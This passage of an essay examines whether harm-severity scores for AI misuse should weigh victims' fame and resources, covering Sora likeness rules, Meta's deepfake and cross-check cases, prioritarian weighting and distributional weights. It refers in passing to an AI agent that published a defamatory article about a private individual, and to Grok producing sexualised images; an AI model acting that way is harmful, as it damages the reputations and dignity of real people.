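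Meta also removes coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, once it has enough context. Its list of such people includes human rights defenders, election officials, victims of violent events and minorities in conflict zones. The list has no category for people who lack money or legal help.

### Likenesses in image and video generators

AI developers have often given famous people more protection than private individuals. OpenAI launched the Sora app, which makes videos from written descriptions, on 30 September 2025. Users soon made videos of celebrities, and OpenAI tightened its rules within three weeks. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that the company acted after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and the family of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI also agreed to respond "expeditiously"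 to future complaints.

OpenAI's later rules, *Creating with Sora safely*, described measures to block depictions of public figures unless they had opted in through "characters", a feature that lets people decide who may use their face and voice. SecurityBrief UK reported that for photos of family and friends, users only had to attest that the people shown had consented.

An abuser could get round that requirement with one false statement. Even if the bookkeeper had set up a character of her own, someone could still have uploaded her photo and lied about her consent. She did have some protection, because OpenAI moderated videos made from photos of people more strictly and always watermarked them when users shared them. OpenAI had been more cautious at launch, when it said in its *Sora 2* system card that it was restricting uploads of images showing a photorealistic person. That restriction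 protected everyone, whether or not they were famous.

Part of the reason for the difference is probably technical. A developer can build a filter that recognises a few thousand famous names and faces, but the system cannot identify a private individual or determine whether she agreed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* noted in 2025 that Google's Veo 3 and most other video generators already had safeguards against celebrity likenesses. There is also a good argument for blocking public figures first, since a fabricated video of a president could mislead millions of people.

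Influence also seems to affect who is protected. OpenAI let authorised representatives of dead public figures ask it to block the figures' likenesses, but according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, it otherwise continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities. Protection after death therefore depended on having a family or estate that would ask. Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* noted that the definition of a public figure was unsettled.

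A rule that favours famous people doesn't guarantee that they are safe. Grok made sexualised images of celebrities and private individuals alike in 2026.

### Two images and one removal bank

In 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, ruled on two cases of sexual deepfakes, one from India and one from the United States. *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (Williams, 2024) quotes a statement by the Board's co-chair, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, on why it paired them. She said that Meta was "quicker and more effective" at moderating content in some markets and languages than in others, and that the Board wanted to know whether the company was protecting all women fairly.

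The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which an Instagram account devoted to AI-made or AI-altered pictures of Indian women posted a nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported the image as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the user went to the Board and the Board took the case.

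The other image, posted in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed someone groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. Meta's systems removed it automatically. Meta's specialists had already removed an identical image posted by another user and added it to a bank that the company uses to find and delete copies.

The Board asked why Meta had not added the Indian woman's image to the bank. Meta replied that it had relied on press reports when it banked the American's image, and that there were no such reports about the image of the Indian woman. It also said that staff generally have to approve each addition, because a bank can also remove images that should stay up. Meta banked the Indian woman's image after the Board asked about it.

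Both women were public figures, so the cases don't directly compare a famous victim with an unknown one, but they do show how a system that relies on the press can favour victims whom the press covers. Private individuals very rarely get such coverage. The Oversight Board warned that victims without a public profile must either accept that the images will spread or search for every copy and report it, and it told Meta not to rely too heavily on press reports. Fame may also have helped the Indian woman, because the user who reported her image was worried about explicit pictures of celebrities on Instagram. Strangers are less likely to recognise a private individual in a nude image, let alone know that she didn't consent to it.

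The Board made four recommendations:

- Move the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" from the rules on bullying to those on adult sexual exploitation.
- Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".
- Replace "photoshop" with a broader term.
- Treat signs that AI made or altered an image as evidence that the person shown did not consent.

By November 2026, Meta had replaced "photoshop" with "digitally created/altered content", but it had kept the word "derogatory" and left the ban among its rules on bullying. The ban's placement matters because victims have to know which rule to cite. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps people get such images removed, told the Board it had never heard of the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". If specialists did not know the rule, few victims would have found it on their own.

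While the Board was considering the cases, Meta also clarified that its separate ban on nudity covers realistic AI images. That ban helps all victims, but only for the kinds of nudity it covers. The Board considered asking Meta to presume that every intimate image is non-consensual unless there are signs of consent. It decided against this because Meta would remove too many legitimate images and its automated tools could not apply the rule.

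### Cross-check

Fame can also protect the person who posts harmful content. Under its cross-check programme, Meta gave posts by certain prominent users extra review before removing them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In one case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Meta took them down.

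Meta wanted to avoid wrongly removing posts that many people would see. But in December 2022, the Oversight Board found that the programme seemed designed more to serve Meta's business than to protect human rights. Decisions about these users' posts took more than five days on average, and the posts generally stayed up in the meantime. If a post's views halve each day, as in the earlier example, it gets about 97% of its total views in the first five days. The Board recommended that Meta hide the most harmful posts while it reviewed them. In 2023, Meta agreed to adopt most of the Board's recommendations, at least in part.

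The attacker's fame matters as well as the victim's. If a celebrity with 50 million followers accused the bookkeeper of theft, the bookkeeper could not reach that audience to respond. If the post broke the rules, extra review under Meta's cross-check program could have delayed its removal.

### What people think makes online harm severe

The distinction between public figures and private individuals might also reflect what most people believe about harm. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts, mostly in content moderation, and 12 ordinary social media users. Participants sorted 20 categories of harmful content by severity and explained their choices.

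Thirty-four people raised agency, meaning whether the victim had a choice about the harm or the circumstances that led to it. Twenty-two raised vulnerability, usually that of children, animals or marginalised groups. Agency resembles the Supreme Court's argument about voluntary exposure, which the Court also ranked above the chance to reply. But the counts don't measure how much weight people gave each factor. Scheuerman and colleagues also asked some participants directly about factors from earlier interviews, which probably increased the counts.

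Considering a victim's agency can easily lead to blaming the victim. One participant considered non-consensual sexual images less important because he thought of the victim as someone who had chosen to share them with the wrong person. An assessor who gave less weight to harms that victims had "accepted" could make the same mistake with a woman who posts photos of herself or runs for office.

One expert pointed out that sextortion usually happens in private messages, so victims don't know whom to turn to and don't feel they have "the same recourse" as someone who is called a slur. She was comparing two kinds of abuse, not victims who differed in wealth or fame. Participants disagreed about whether public or private abuse was worse. Another expert stressed that public harassment drives people out of public debate.

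*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, a larger study by the same research group (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues), surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries to measure the severity of 66 types of content. For each of 33 randomly chosen types, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts, after adjusting for differences between people and currencies, to get a severity score.

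People in all eight countries rated harm to vulnerable groups, such as child abuse, as the most severe overall. They agreed much less about other content. Egyptians ranked non-consensual intimate images as relatively severe, while Americans and Brazilians ranked them as relatively mild. This may be because such images have worse consequences for women in conservative societies, where families may punish the victim. If so, a global base score would understate the harm from these images in some countries and overstate it in others.

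Jiang and colleagues also found that severity ratings depend on the scale. Americans rated the worst type of content almost 15 times as severe as the mildest when they answered in money, but only 1.9 times when they rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. A rule that raised harms to vulnerable victims by one point could therefore make a much bigger difference than it appeared to.

Neither study tests the distinction between public figures and private individuals. The 20 categories that Scheuerman and colleagues used did not specify whether the victim was famous or could afford a lawyer. Researchers could test the distinction by describing the same false accusation to every participant and changing only the victim's fame, savings or number of followers.

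### People who don't fit the distinction

The Supreme Court assumed in 1974 that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare". That assumption looks much weaker now that a stranger's video can make someone famous in an afternoon. If 5 million people watch a clip of a woman losing her temper in a shop, her own account may still have only 300 followers. She has the exposure of a public figure, but she didn't choose it and lacks a public figure's means of reply.

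Meta has partly adapted to this. In 2021 it began to treat activists and journalists as "involuntary" public figures because it thought they were in the public eye for their work, not their public personas (Insurance Journal, 2021). Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) gave the same reason for increasing their protection. Adults who become famous against their will now get Tier 2 protections.

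Meta's Tier 2 gives people with involuntary fame less protection than they had as private individuals. Before the attack on Scott Shambaugh, he could probably have reported an insult to his character under Tier 3. After the press covered the attack, Meta might have classed him as involuntarily famous and left the same insult up. The US Supreme Court ruled against this kind of result in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), holding that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making their target a public figure. Meta could adopt a similar rule by ignoring any fame that came from the attack itself.

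Both of the reasons in *Gertz* work well for a false claim about a female politician's voting record. She can usually get press coverage for her answer, and she accepted scrutiny of her work when she ran for office. Neither reason works for a sexual deepfake of her. Running for office does not mean accepting sexual abuse. The Oversight Board found that labelling such images as fake would not be enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing them, whether or not anyone is deceived. A press conference would not help much either, and might send more people to look for the image.

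The consequences can also be worse for politicians. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, told the Board that a deepfake could damage a candidate's standing during an election and, in some countries, endanger her life. Voters also lose if women decide not to run. In 2021 Meta extended its protection of public figures to cover degrading sexual attacks, giving pornographic cartoons of elected women as an example. Its current ban on derogatory sexualised images protects everyone. This seems right, because fame gives a victim almost no defence against that harm.

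Fame gives celebrities a better chance to reply to a false story, but it also increases the harm. Suppose a false story about a singer reaches a million people and her reply reaches 30% of them, while a false story about a bookkeeper reaches 2,000 people and her reply reaches 5%. The singer's reply reaches six times the share of readers, yet 700,000 people have seen only the false story about her, compared with 1,900 for the bookkeeper. These counts don't establish who loses more, because one of those 1,900 may be about to offer the bookkeeper a job. But an assessor who lowered the singer's score because she can reply, without raising it for the size of the audience, would be ignoring the harm that fame adds.

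Fame also attracts attacks. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of 15,000 deepfake videos found online in 2019, in which 96% were pornographic and 99% of those used the faces of female celebrities. AI tools have since made it easy to target anyone with a photo online. In the 2026 study of Grok described in the previous section, celebrities were only about a quarter of the targets. The samples are too different to measure a trend, but we would expect celebrities' share of targets to fall as deepfakes become easier to make.

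### Whether fame is a good proxy

Fame is a reasonable guide to whether someone can answer a false claim in public. It is also easy to use, because a moderator can check a follower count in seconds, whereas asking about savings would be slow and intrusive. But it is little help in telling private individuals apart, and they make up nearly all victims. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 victims are public figures, and that 40 of them can reply effectively, as can 95 of the 950 private individuals. An assessor who assumes that only the public figures can reply will be right about 895 victims. If she assumes that nobody can reply, she will be right about 865. Knowing who is famous adds only 30 correct judgements, and most of the people who can reply are private individuals.

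These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. They show how fame can predict well for the few people who have it but still be of little use in ranking everyone else. Shambaugh and the bookkeeper were both private individuals before the agent's article, so any rule based on fame would have treated them the same.

Fame is a better guide to whether a victim has an audience than to whether she has other resources, such as savings or legal help. If the harm is a false claim, an assessor has some reason to consider the victim's audience, as long as the assessor also considers how far the claim has spread. An audience is much less useful to a victim of fraud or a sexual deepfake, so fame is a poor reason to lower the harm score in those cases.

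## Whether equal losses should count for more when the victim has less

Suppose an assessor could measure every loss exactly, accounting for how much Shambaugh's reply limited the damage to him, how long the bookkeeper went without work, and how much sleep each of them lost. Suppose also that the same article lowered each person's well-being by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, Shambaugh's from 80 to 70 and the bookkeeper's from 50 to 40. In the formula *p* × *L* × *w*, *L* is then the same for both. The question is whether the bookkeeper's loss should get a higher moral weight, *w*, because she was worse off to begin with.

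A priority weight, which counts equal losses for more when the victim has less, needs a justification that still holds after we have counted the full loss. Many people will favor such a weight, but they may be picturing a larger loss rather than an equal one. When we imagine an accusation against someone who is short of money, we picture the missed rent and the months of worry. These make her loss larger, and the 10 points already include them.

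### The priority view

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would gain from the city, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Utilitarians would disagree because, as Parfit (1997) points out, they consider only the size of the benefit.

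Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, gave the name "Priority View" to the idea, also called prioritarianism, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit contrasted it with the belief that inequality is bad in itself. That belief implies that if an AI agent ruined the reputation of everybody who had a good one, the attack would be good in one respect, because people would become more equal, even though it helped nobody. The Priority View implies that nothing about the attack would be good. On this view, the bookkeeper's loss counts for more because her own life is going worse, and it would count for just as much if Shambaugh didn't exist.

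The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed prioritarianism into a method for policy analysis, which he explains in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the well-being levels of everyone affected, the value of an outcome is

*g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂) + … + *g*(*u*ₙ)

where *g* is a concave function, meaning that it always rises but rises more slowly at higher levels. The square root is a simple example:

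- Shambaugh's loss: √80 − √70 ≈ 0.58
- The bookkeeper's loss: √50 − √40 ≈ 0.75

Her loss counts about 29% more than his, so if his *w* is 1, hers is about 1.29. Shambaugh would have to lose 12.8 points for his loss to be as bad as hers. With a logarithm instead of a square root, her loss would count 67% more.

The choice between such functions is a moral judgement. One way to make it is to imagine taking a point of well-being from someone at 80 to help someone at 20, and to ask how much of that point could be lost before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Someone who would accept losing up to half of it should use the square root, and someone who would accept losing up to three-quarters should use the logarithm.

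The weights also depend on where the scale starts. If we added 100 points to everybody's level, each loss would still be 10 points, but with the square root the bookkeeper's loss would count only 10% more than Shambaugh's. A prioritarian therefore needs a non-arbitrary zero, such as a life no better than not living at all. The severity scales that AI developers and testers use have no such zero, because they measure harms rather than how well the victims' lives are going.

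Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different problem in 2009, about risk to a single person. Suppose a platform can handle a woman's complaint in two ways. The first would leave her well-being at 66 for certain. The second has an equal chance of leaving it at 36 or at 100, for an average of 68. If these numbers already take account of how she feels about risk, the second option seems better for her. But with the square root, the average value of the second option is (6 + 10) / 2 = 8, while the first is worth √66 ≈ 8.12. The prioritarian would choose the option that is worse for her in expectation, even though the choice affects nobody else.

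Parfit defended his view in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), where he discussed the moral difference between acts that affect one person and acts that affect several. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the principle that it matters more to benefit people who are worse off, but concludes that the full theory fails. It seems sensible for a harm assessment to use a priority weight only to compare different victims. An assessor who is unsure how badly one victim will fare can use that victim's expected loss.

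### Dependence and disadvantages that spread

Other philosophers have given reasons to protect people with few resources that don't depend on how well their lives are going overall. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we owe more to our children, friends and clients than to strangers because they depend on us, rather than because we took on these duties voluntarily, which is the usual explanation. If someone's interests are vulnerable to our choices, we have a special responsibility to protect them, and it is stronger the more we can affect those interests. On this account, a platform that can take down a false article has a duty to the article's target even if it never promised her anything.

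However, this doesn't support a priority weight when the losses are equal. If the platform can save Shambaugh and the bookkeeper 10 points each, it can affect their interests equally, so its duties to them are equally strong. The bookkeeper depends on the platform more than Shambaugh does only if he has other ways to limit the damage. In that case, he would lose less without the platform's help, and that difference should be counted in *L*.

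Goodin's argument is more useful for deciding who should help. A singer with excellent lawyers may still depend entirely on X to remove a sexual deepfake from its platform. Under Goodin's argument, she would have a strong claim against the company despite her wealth. A regulator that can't remove the image would have a different duty to her.

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a disadvantage "corrosive" if it leads to others. Someone who loses her job may then lose her home, and later her health. Wolff and de-Shalit want governments to find these disadvantages and deal with them early.

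Suppose every loss of 10 points has a 40% chance of causing another loss of the same size if the victim has no savings or support, and a 10% chance if she has them. The expected total loss is 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points without savings or support and 10 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11.1 points with them. An assessor who knows only about the first loss could reasonably score the case 50% higher when the victim has no savings or support. But this is a correction to *L*, because it estimates losses that haven't happened yet. If the assessor has already included those losses, raising *w* to account for them would count them twice.

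Wolff and de-Shalit also argue that disadvantages cluster, so the same people tend to do badly in many parts of life at once, and that governments should try to break up these clusters. Their argument gives a reason to care who bears a loss, even when its size is fixed. It is close to the priority view, but it considers several parts of a person's life separately instead of combining them into one total.

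### The case for equal claims

Someone might object that people who lose the same amount have the same claim to help. Utilitarians believe this because they care only about the total, but people who aren't utilitarians can believe it too. If a platform owes all its users protection from false accusations, it has failed Shambaugh and the bookkeeper equally, and if it has time for only one of their complaints, it could fairly toss a coin.

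Everyone's equal worth isn't enough to justify equal weights, though people sometimes defend them that way. Arneson (2014) separates the claim that all persons have equal dignity and worth from the claim that a benefit is morally more valuable the worse off its recipient would be without it. A prioritarian can accept both. If Shambaugh and the bookkeeper swapped positions, their weights would swap too, so neither of them counts for more as a person.

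A better argument for equal weights is that reducing existing inequality between victims isn't the assessor's job. The bookkeeper was 30 points below Shambaugh before the attack, for reasons unrelated to the agent or the platform. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should generally redistribute through taxes rather than other legal rules, because taxes can help the poor without also distorting what those rules regulate. By the same reasoning, a moderator should deal with the harm and leave the gap between the victims to the government.

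This argument is persuasive for small financial losses, which money can fix. It works less well for a ruined reputation, because taxes can't transfer reputation from Shambaugh to the bookkeeper. It also assumes that the tax system redistributes money to people who have less, and the bookkeeper may have reason to doubt that it does.

Ethical theories favour different victims, so an assessor can't settle the question by consulting them in general. According to *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, harms to the most disadvantaged are especially urgent under Rawlsian justice, a harm is severe under the ethics of care when it betrays someone in a dependent relationship, and violating a duty to any individual is objectionable under deontology. The bookkeeper would get extra weight under Rawlsian justice, but not necessarily under the other two.

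The disagreement may matter less in practice than in philosophy. A weight of about 1.3 changes the order of two cases only if the better-off victim's loss is larger by less than about 30%. Recovery times could easily differ by more than that, as they did in the earlier model, where they were 4 days and 60 days. An assessor who got *L* right and ignored *w* would still put most cases in the order a moderate prioritarian would choose. This would no longer be true if *g* were much more steeply curved.

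### Standard victims and actual victims

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether to measure a harm by its effect on a typical victim or on the actual one. Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg, in *Gauging Criminal Harm* (1991), chose the typical victim as the basis for ranking crimes. They first ask which interests a crime affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. Then they ask how deeply it cuts into the victim's living standard, using four levels:

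1. Subsistence: the victim's survival with basic human capacities intact.
2. Minimal well-being: a basic level of comfort and dignity.
3. Adequate well-being.
4. Enhancement: quality of life beyond what is merely adequate.

They rate a crime as most serious if it threatens subsistence and least serious if it affects only enhancement. They lower the rating if the crime created a risk of harm without causing it. They use "living standard" to mean the resources and capabilities that people ordinarily need for a good life, not how happy a particular victim is.

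A theft of $1,000 would probably affect a typical victim's adequate well-being at most, but it could threaten the minimal well-being of a tenant who is about to be evicted. The scale could record this difference if the assessor applied it to the individual victim. For ordinary cases, von Hirsch and Jareborg instead grade the standard offence, and they leave unusual circumstances to special rules that raise or lower the sentence. This approach makes sense because thieves often don't know how much money their victims have, and legislators have to set penalties before the crime happens. A developer who gives a type of AI misuse a base score is in much the same position as those legislators.

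Under the "eggshell skull" rule, courts hold a wrongdoer liable for the full harm to a victim, including any harm due to the victim's unusual vulnerability. If a careless driver hits a man with an unusually thin skull, the driver must compensate him for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised.

English judges took longer to apply this rule to victims who were short of money. In *The Liesbosch* (1933), the owners of a sunken dredger couldn't afford to buy a replacement, and the House of Lords refused to compensate them for the extra costs this caused. Seventy years later, in *Lagden v O'Connor*, the Lords departed from that decision. A driver whose car had been damaged was too poor to pay for a hire car in advance, so he used a company that gave him credit but charged more than the ordinary rate. The Lords decided by three to two that he could recover the higher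 charge.

*Lagden* is a clear precedent for counting a victim's lack of savings, but only as part of *L*. A court awards two claimants the same amount for the same loss, even if one is poorer. The rule can favour the rich, since a driver who injures a surgeon will usually owe far more in lost earnings than one who injures a cleaner.

Judges sometimes punish offenders more when the victim was vulnerable. Under the US federal sentencing guidelines, an offender who knew or should have known that the victim was unusually vulnerable moves up two levels on the sentencing scale. For a first offender at level 20, this raises the recommended range from 33–41 months to 41–51 months. Victims can qualify because of age, physical or mental condition, or another particular susceptibility to the crime, so poverty alone may not be enough. In 2015 the US Sentencing Commission added an increase for frauds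 that cause substantial financial hardship, for example by bankrupting the victim or wiping out a retirement fund.

The increase for vulnerable victims probably has more to do with blame than with priority weighting, though it looks like a priority weight. The requirement that the offender knew about the victim's condition makes more sense as a response to people who deliberately pick on someone defenceless than as a way to measure harm, because the victim's loss is the same whether or not the offender knew. To prevent double counting, the guidelines also explicitly bar judges from applying the increase if the rule for that offence already accounts for the same factor, such as the victim's age.

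### How governments weight income

Governments have put numbers on the idea that a loss of money matters more to someone who has less. British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) to compare the costs and benefits of proposals. It gives each income group a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

A group on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.41. Officials first adjust incomes for household size, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must present weighted estimates next to unweighted ones, so that ministers can see what the weights changed. HM Treasury doesn't expect this work for every proposal, and a description is enough if the effects on different groups are small.

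HM Treasury published this edition in February 2026 and has withdrawn the earlier ones. Its exponent of 1.3 is higher than the 1.0 HM Treasury uses for discounting. Corry (2026), in *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, welcomed the new edition but thought political will would matter more for where the government invests.

Officials also have to work out who ends up with a gain or a loss. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026) reviews a method for using the weights and considers how benefits pass from one market into another. If a new bus route raises rents, for instance, some of the tenants' gain goes to their landlords. When a bank refunds a fraud victim, the weight for the refunded part of the loss should depend on the income of whoever bears the bank's costs, not the victim's income.

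The United States briefly had a similar formula. *Circular A-4* (2023), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told federal agencies how to analyse regulations. It let them weight costs and benefits by income with an exponent of 1.4, which gives a weight of about 2.6 for people on half the median income and 0.38 for people on twice the median. OMB observed that an ordinary analysis also uses weights, since adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

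OMB required agencies to apply the same weights to costs as to benefits, which can make a protective measure look worse. Suppose a new fraud check saves $100,000 for customers on twice the median income but costs customers on half the median $60,000. Without weights, the check has a net benefit of $40,000. With OMB's weights, it has a net cost of about $120,000. An assessor who weighted only the harms to victims would miss the extra weight on the poorer customers' costs.

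Agencies could treat the weighted figure as their main estimate if they also showed the traditional one. *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis* argued that weighted figures should only be supplementary, because a single number could hide both the total effect and who bears it. A severity score that mixed the size of a loss with the victim's circumstances would have the same problem.

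The US formula lasted just over a year. According to Robinson, a researcher at Harvard, OMB finalised the circular in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also replaced a companion 2023 document on federal programmes with the 1992 version. Neither older version contains an income formula, so federal agencies lost their official weights. The withdrawal came in an order about deregulation and is little evidence of how much a dollar matters to a poor person.

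None of these are priority weights. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) explains that income weights are meant to make a dollar represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. They convert money into well-being, which is part of measuring *L*. Both governments' formulas then count each unit of well-being equally, so the Green Book is not a precedent for giving equal losses unequal weight.

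### When one fact counts twice

In the logarithmic model, a $1,000 loss reduces well-being about four times as much for a victim with a quarter of the income. If an assessor converts the dollar loss into lost well-being and then multiplies by an income weight of four, the poorer victim's loss counts about sixteen times as much. This counts the same effect twice, because both steps adjust for a dollar being worth more to someone with less money. The error is larger with the governments' exponents.

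| Exponent | Weight for a quarter of the income | Result of applying it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (logarithmic model) | 4 | 16 |
| 1.3 (UK, 2026) | 6.1 | 37 |
| 1.4 (US, 2023–2025) | 7.0 | 49 |

OMB warned agencies about a less obvious version of this mistake. Regulators put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, and richer people would pay more for the same reduction. Suppose one woman has four times another's income and would pay seven times as much. With an exponent of 1.4, each of her dollars gets a seventh of the weight, so the two reductions come out equal. But US agencies already used the same value for everybody. OMB told them not to add income weights to it because such values had "already been weighted by income". Otherwise the poorer woman's life would have counted for seven times as much as the richer woman's. (This works exactly only if willingness to pay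 rises with income at the rate OMB assumed.)

Most harm scores for false accusations and sexual deepfakes resemble that uniform value. If a platform gives every sexual deepfake a base score of 60, the score isn't based on what victims would pay to avoid the harm, so it contains no dollar amount to adjust for income. Multiplying it by an income weight would count the same humiliation as seven times as bad for a woman with a quarter of another victim's income. If she does suffer more, for instance because she can't afford therapy, the assessor should estimate that effect directly.

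A priority weight is a separate step, and it is not an error if the assessor applies it to well-being levels. Suppose a thief takes $1,000 from each of two people. The richer victim falls from 80 to 79, and the poorer falls from 50 to 46. The conversion from money to well-being has already made the poorer victim's loss four times as large. With the square root, the priority weight then raises the ratio to about 5.1:

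(√50 − √46) / (√80 − √79) ≈ 5.1

Her poverty raises the score at both steps, but for different reasons. It makes each dollar more useful to her, and it is part of why her life is going worse. One reason can apply without the other. A millionaire with a painful terminal illness might be at only 30. Losing $1,000 would barely affect him, so his loss would be tiny after the conversion from money, but a prioritarian would give it a high weight because his life is going badly. For a contented monk with no income, the converted loss would be large but its weight would be low.

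Double counting is hard to detect from the final number alone. An exponent of 2 also gives a poorer victim sixteen times the weight, and someone might choose it because they believe the value of a dollar falls that fast. To distinguish that choice from a mistake, a reviewer needs separate figures for the original dollar loss, its conversion into well-being and any priority weight.

### Objections to giving some victims extra weight

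If a well-known actor's complaint about a sexual deepfake waits in a queue behind a poorer woman's, the actor could reasonably say that the platform has discounted what happened to her. A prioritarian can reply that her loss still counts as bad, because *g* always rises with well-being. Setting the lowest weight at 1, so that nobody's score falls below the base score, would make little practical difference, because only the order matters in a queue, and weights of 1 and 1.29 produce the same order as weights of 0.78 and 1.

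So the actor does lose something, and a defence of priority weights has to admit it. The defence can reply that someone has to wait, and that waiting is easier to justify to the person whose life is going better. This reply is more convincing if she waits an extra hour than if the platform never gets to her complaint. The objection is also much stronger if the platform judges her by her wealth or fame alone, since a rich and famous actor can still be lonely, ill or frightened.

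Extra weight might also insult the people it is meant to help. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagined a government agency that compensates people for being untalented or ugly and sends each of them a letter explaining why. A year earlier, Wolff had made the related point that people may have to reveal things they find shameful about themselves to get help. For example, a bookkeeper who has just read that she is incompetent may not want to tell a platform that she has little money.

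This objection applies more to labels and intrusive questions than to the weight itself. A platform can ask whether a complaint is urgent without asking whether the victim is poor. It should also count the distress its questions cause. If it asks 100 people about their finances and each loses 1 point of well-being, the total loss is 100 points. If the answers let it save 15 points for each of five people, the total gain is 75 points. A weight of 1.29 raises that gain to only about 97, so the platform would do better not to ask.

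Some victims may be less able to recover because they didn't take precautions. Shambaugh had frozen his credit reports and removed his details from data brokers before the attack. If someone else could have done the same but didn't, it may seem wrong for an assessor to give her loss more weight than his. People might also prepare less if the unprepared get more generous help.

Extra help for victims probably weakens their incentive to take precautions only slightly, because they still bear most of their losses. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a 20-point loss by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 2 points. If extra help would recover 2 of the 20 points for a victim who skipped the precaution, taking it is still worth 1.8 points. Only people who put its burden between 1.8 and 2 points would change their minds. Besides, many people skip precautions because they have never heard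 of them or can't afford them.

Fairness is harder to dismiss than incentives. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* sets aside cases in which some people deserve to be better off than others, so his view leaves open whether carelessness should reduce someone's priority. An assessor could accept in principle that it should and still ignore carelessness in practice, because working out who was careless would take a lot of time and would often mean blaming victims. Ignoring carelessness in *L* is easier to justify, because *L* measures how large a loss is, whatever caused it.

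The most serious problem is that resources are a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. As Parfit noted in *Equality or Priority?*, people can be worse off because they are poorer, but also because they are less happy or have fewer opportunities, worse health or shorter lives. Even for someone's finances, a single year's income can be a poor measure. A medical student may earn almost nothing this year but have excellent prospects, which is why OMB allowed agencies to group people by lifetime income or consumption when they had the data.

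An imperfect proxy can still justify some weight, but it should be smaller. Suppose the poorer of two victims is worse off overall in 70% of cases, and the worse-off victim's loss should count 1.3 times as much. If the assessor knows only which victim is poorer, the poorer victim's loss should on average count about 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 1.14 times as much. At 50%, the assessor could not infer from wealth who was worse off, so wealth would justify no priority weight. The victim's savings could still affect how long she takes to recover, and the assessor would count that in *L*.

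## Ways to build victims' resources into a severity scale

An assessor who wants a severity scale to reflect victims' resources has at least five options. She can add points to a base score, multiply the score, show a separate rating of the victim's recourse beside it, assume that every victim has few resources until she learns otherwise, or leave the score alone and use resources only to decide whom to help first. These designs can rank the same victims differently, and most of them need information that assessors often don't have.

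### How engineers score software flaws

Computer security engineers already use a scale that keeps the size of a problem apart from the circumstances of whoever has it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10. (Engineers call these flaws "vulnerabilities", which has nothing to do with the vulnerability of a victim.) FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts the facts about a flaw into four groups:

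- Base: what is true of the flaw everywhere, such as whether attackers can reach it over the internet. The software's maker usually supplies this.
- Threat: whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, which can change over time.
- Environmental: what the flaw means for one organisation. If the organisation keeps a machine on an isolated network, for example, it can lower the score for that machine.
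- Supplemental: other useful facts, including whether a system recovers by itself after an attack. These never change the score.

A hospital and a bakery that run the same program start from the same base score, and the bakery can lower its own score if a failure would do it little harm. Assessors of AI harms could divide the work similarly. A developer, who has no actual victim to consider, would publish a base score for false accusations, and a platform would adjust it when someone complained.

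FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, also requires people who publish a score to include a short code listing the values behind it. A label such as "CVSS-B" or "CVSS-BE" shows whether the score uses only the base facts or the environmental ones too. A reviewer could use a similar code to check whether a harm score had counted a victim's poverty twice.

In practice, many people see only the base score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies base scores for published flaws but no environmental ones, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites a critique arguing that companies often wrongly treat the base score as a measure of overall risk. If developers published base scores for AI harms, platforms might well use them unadjusted too.

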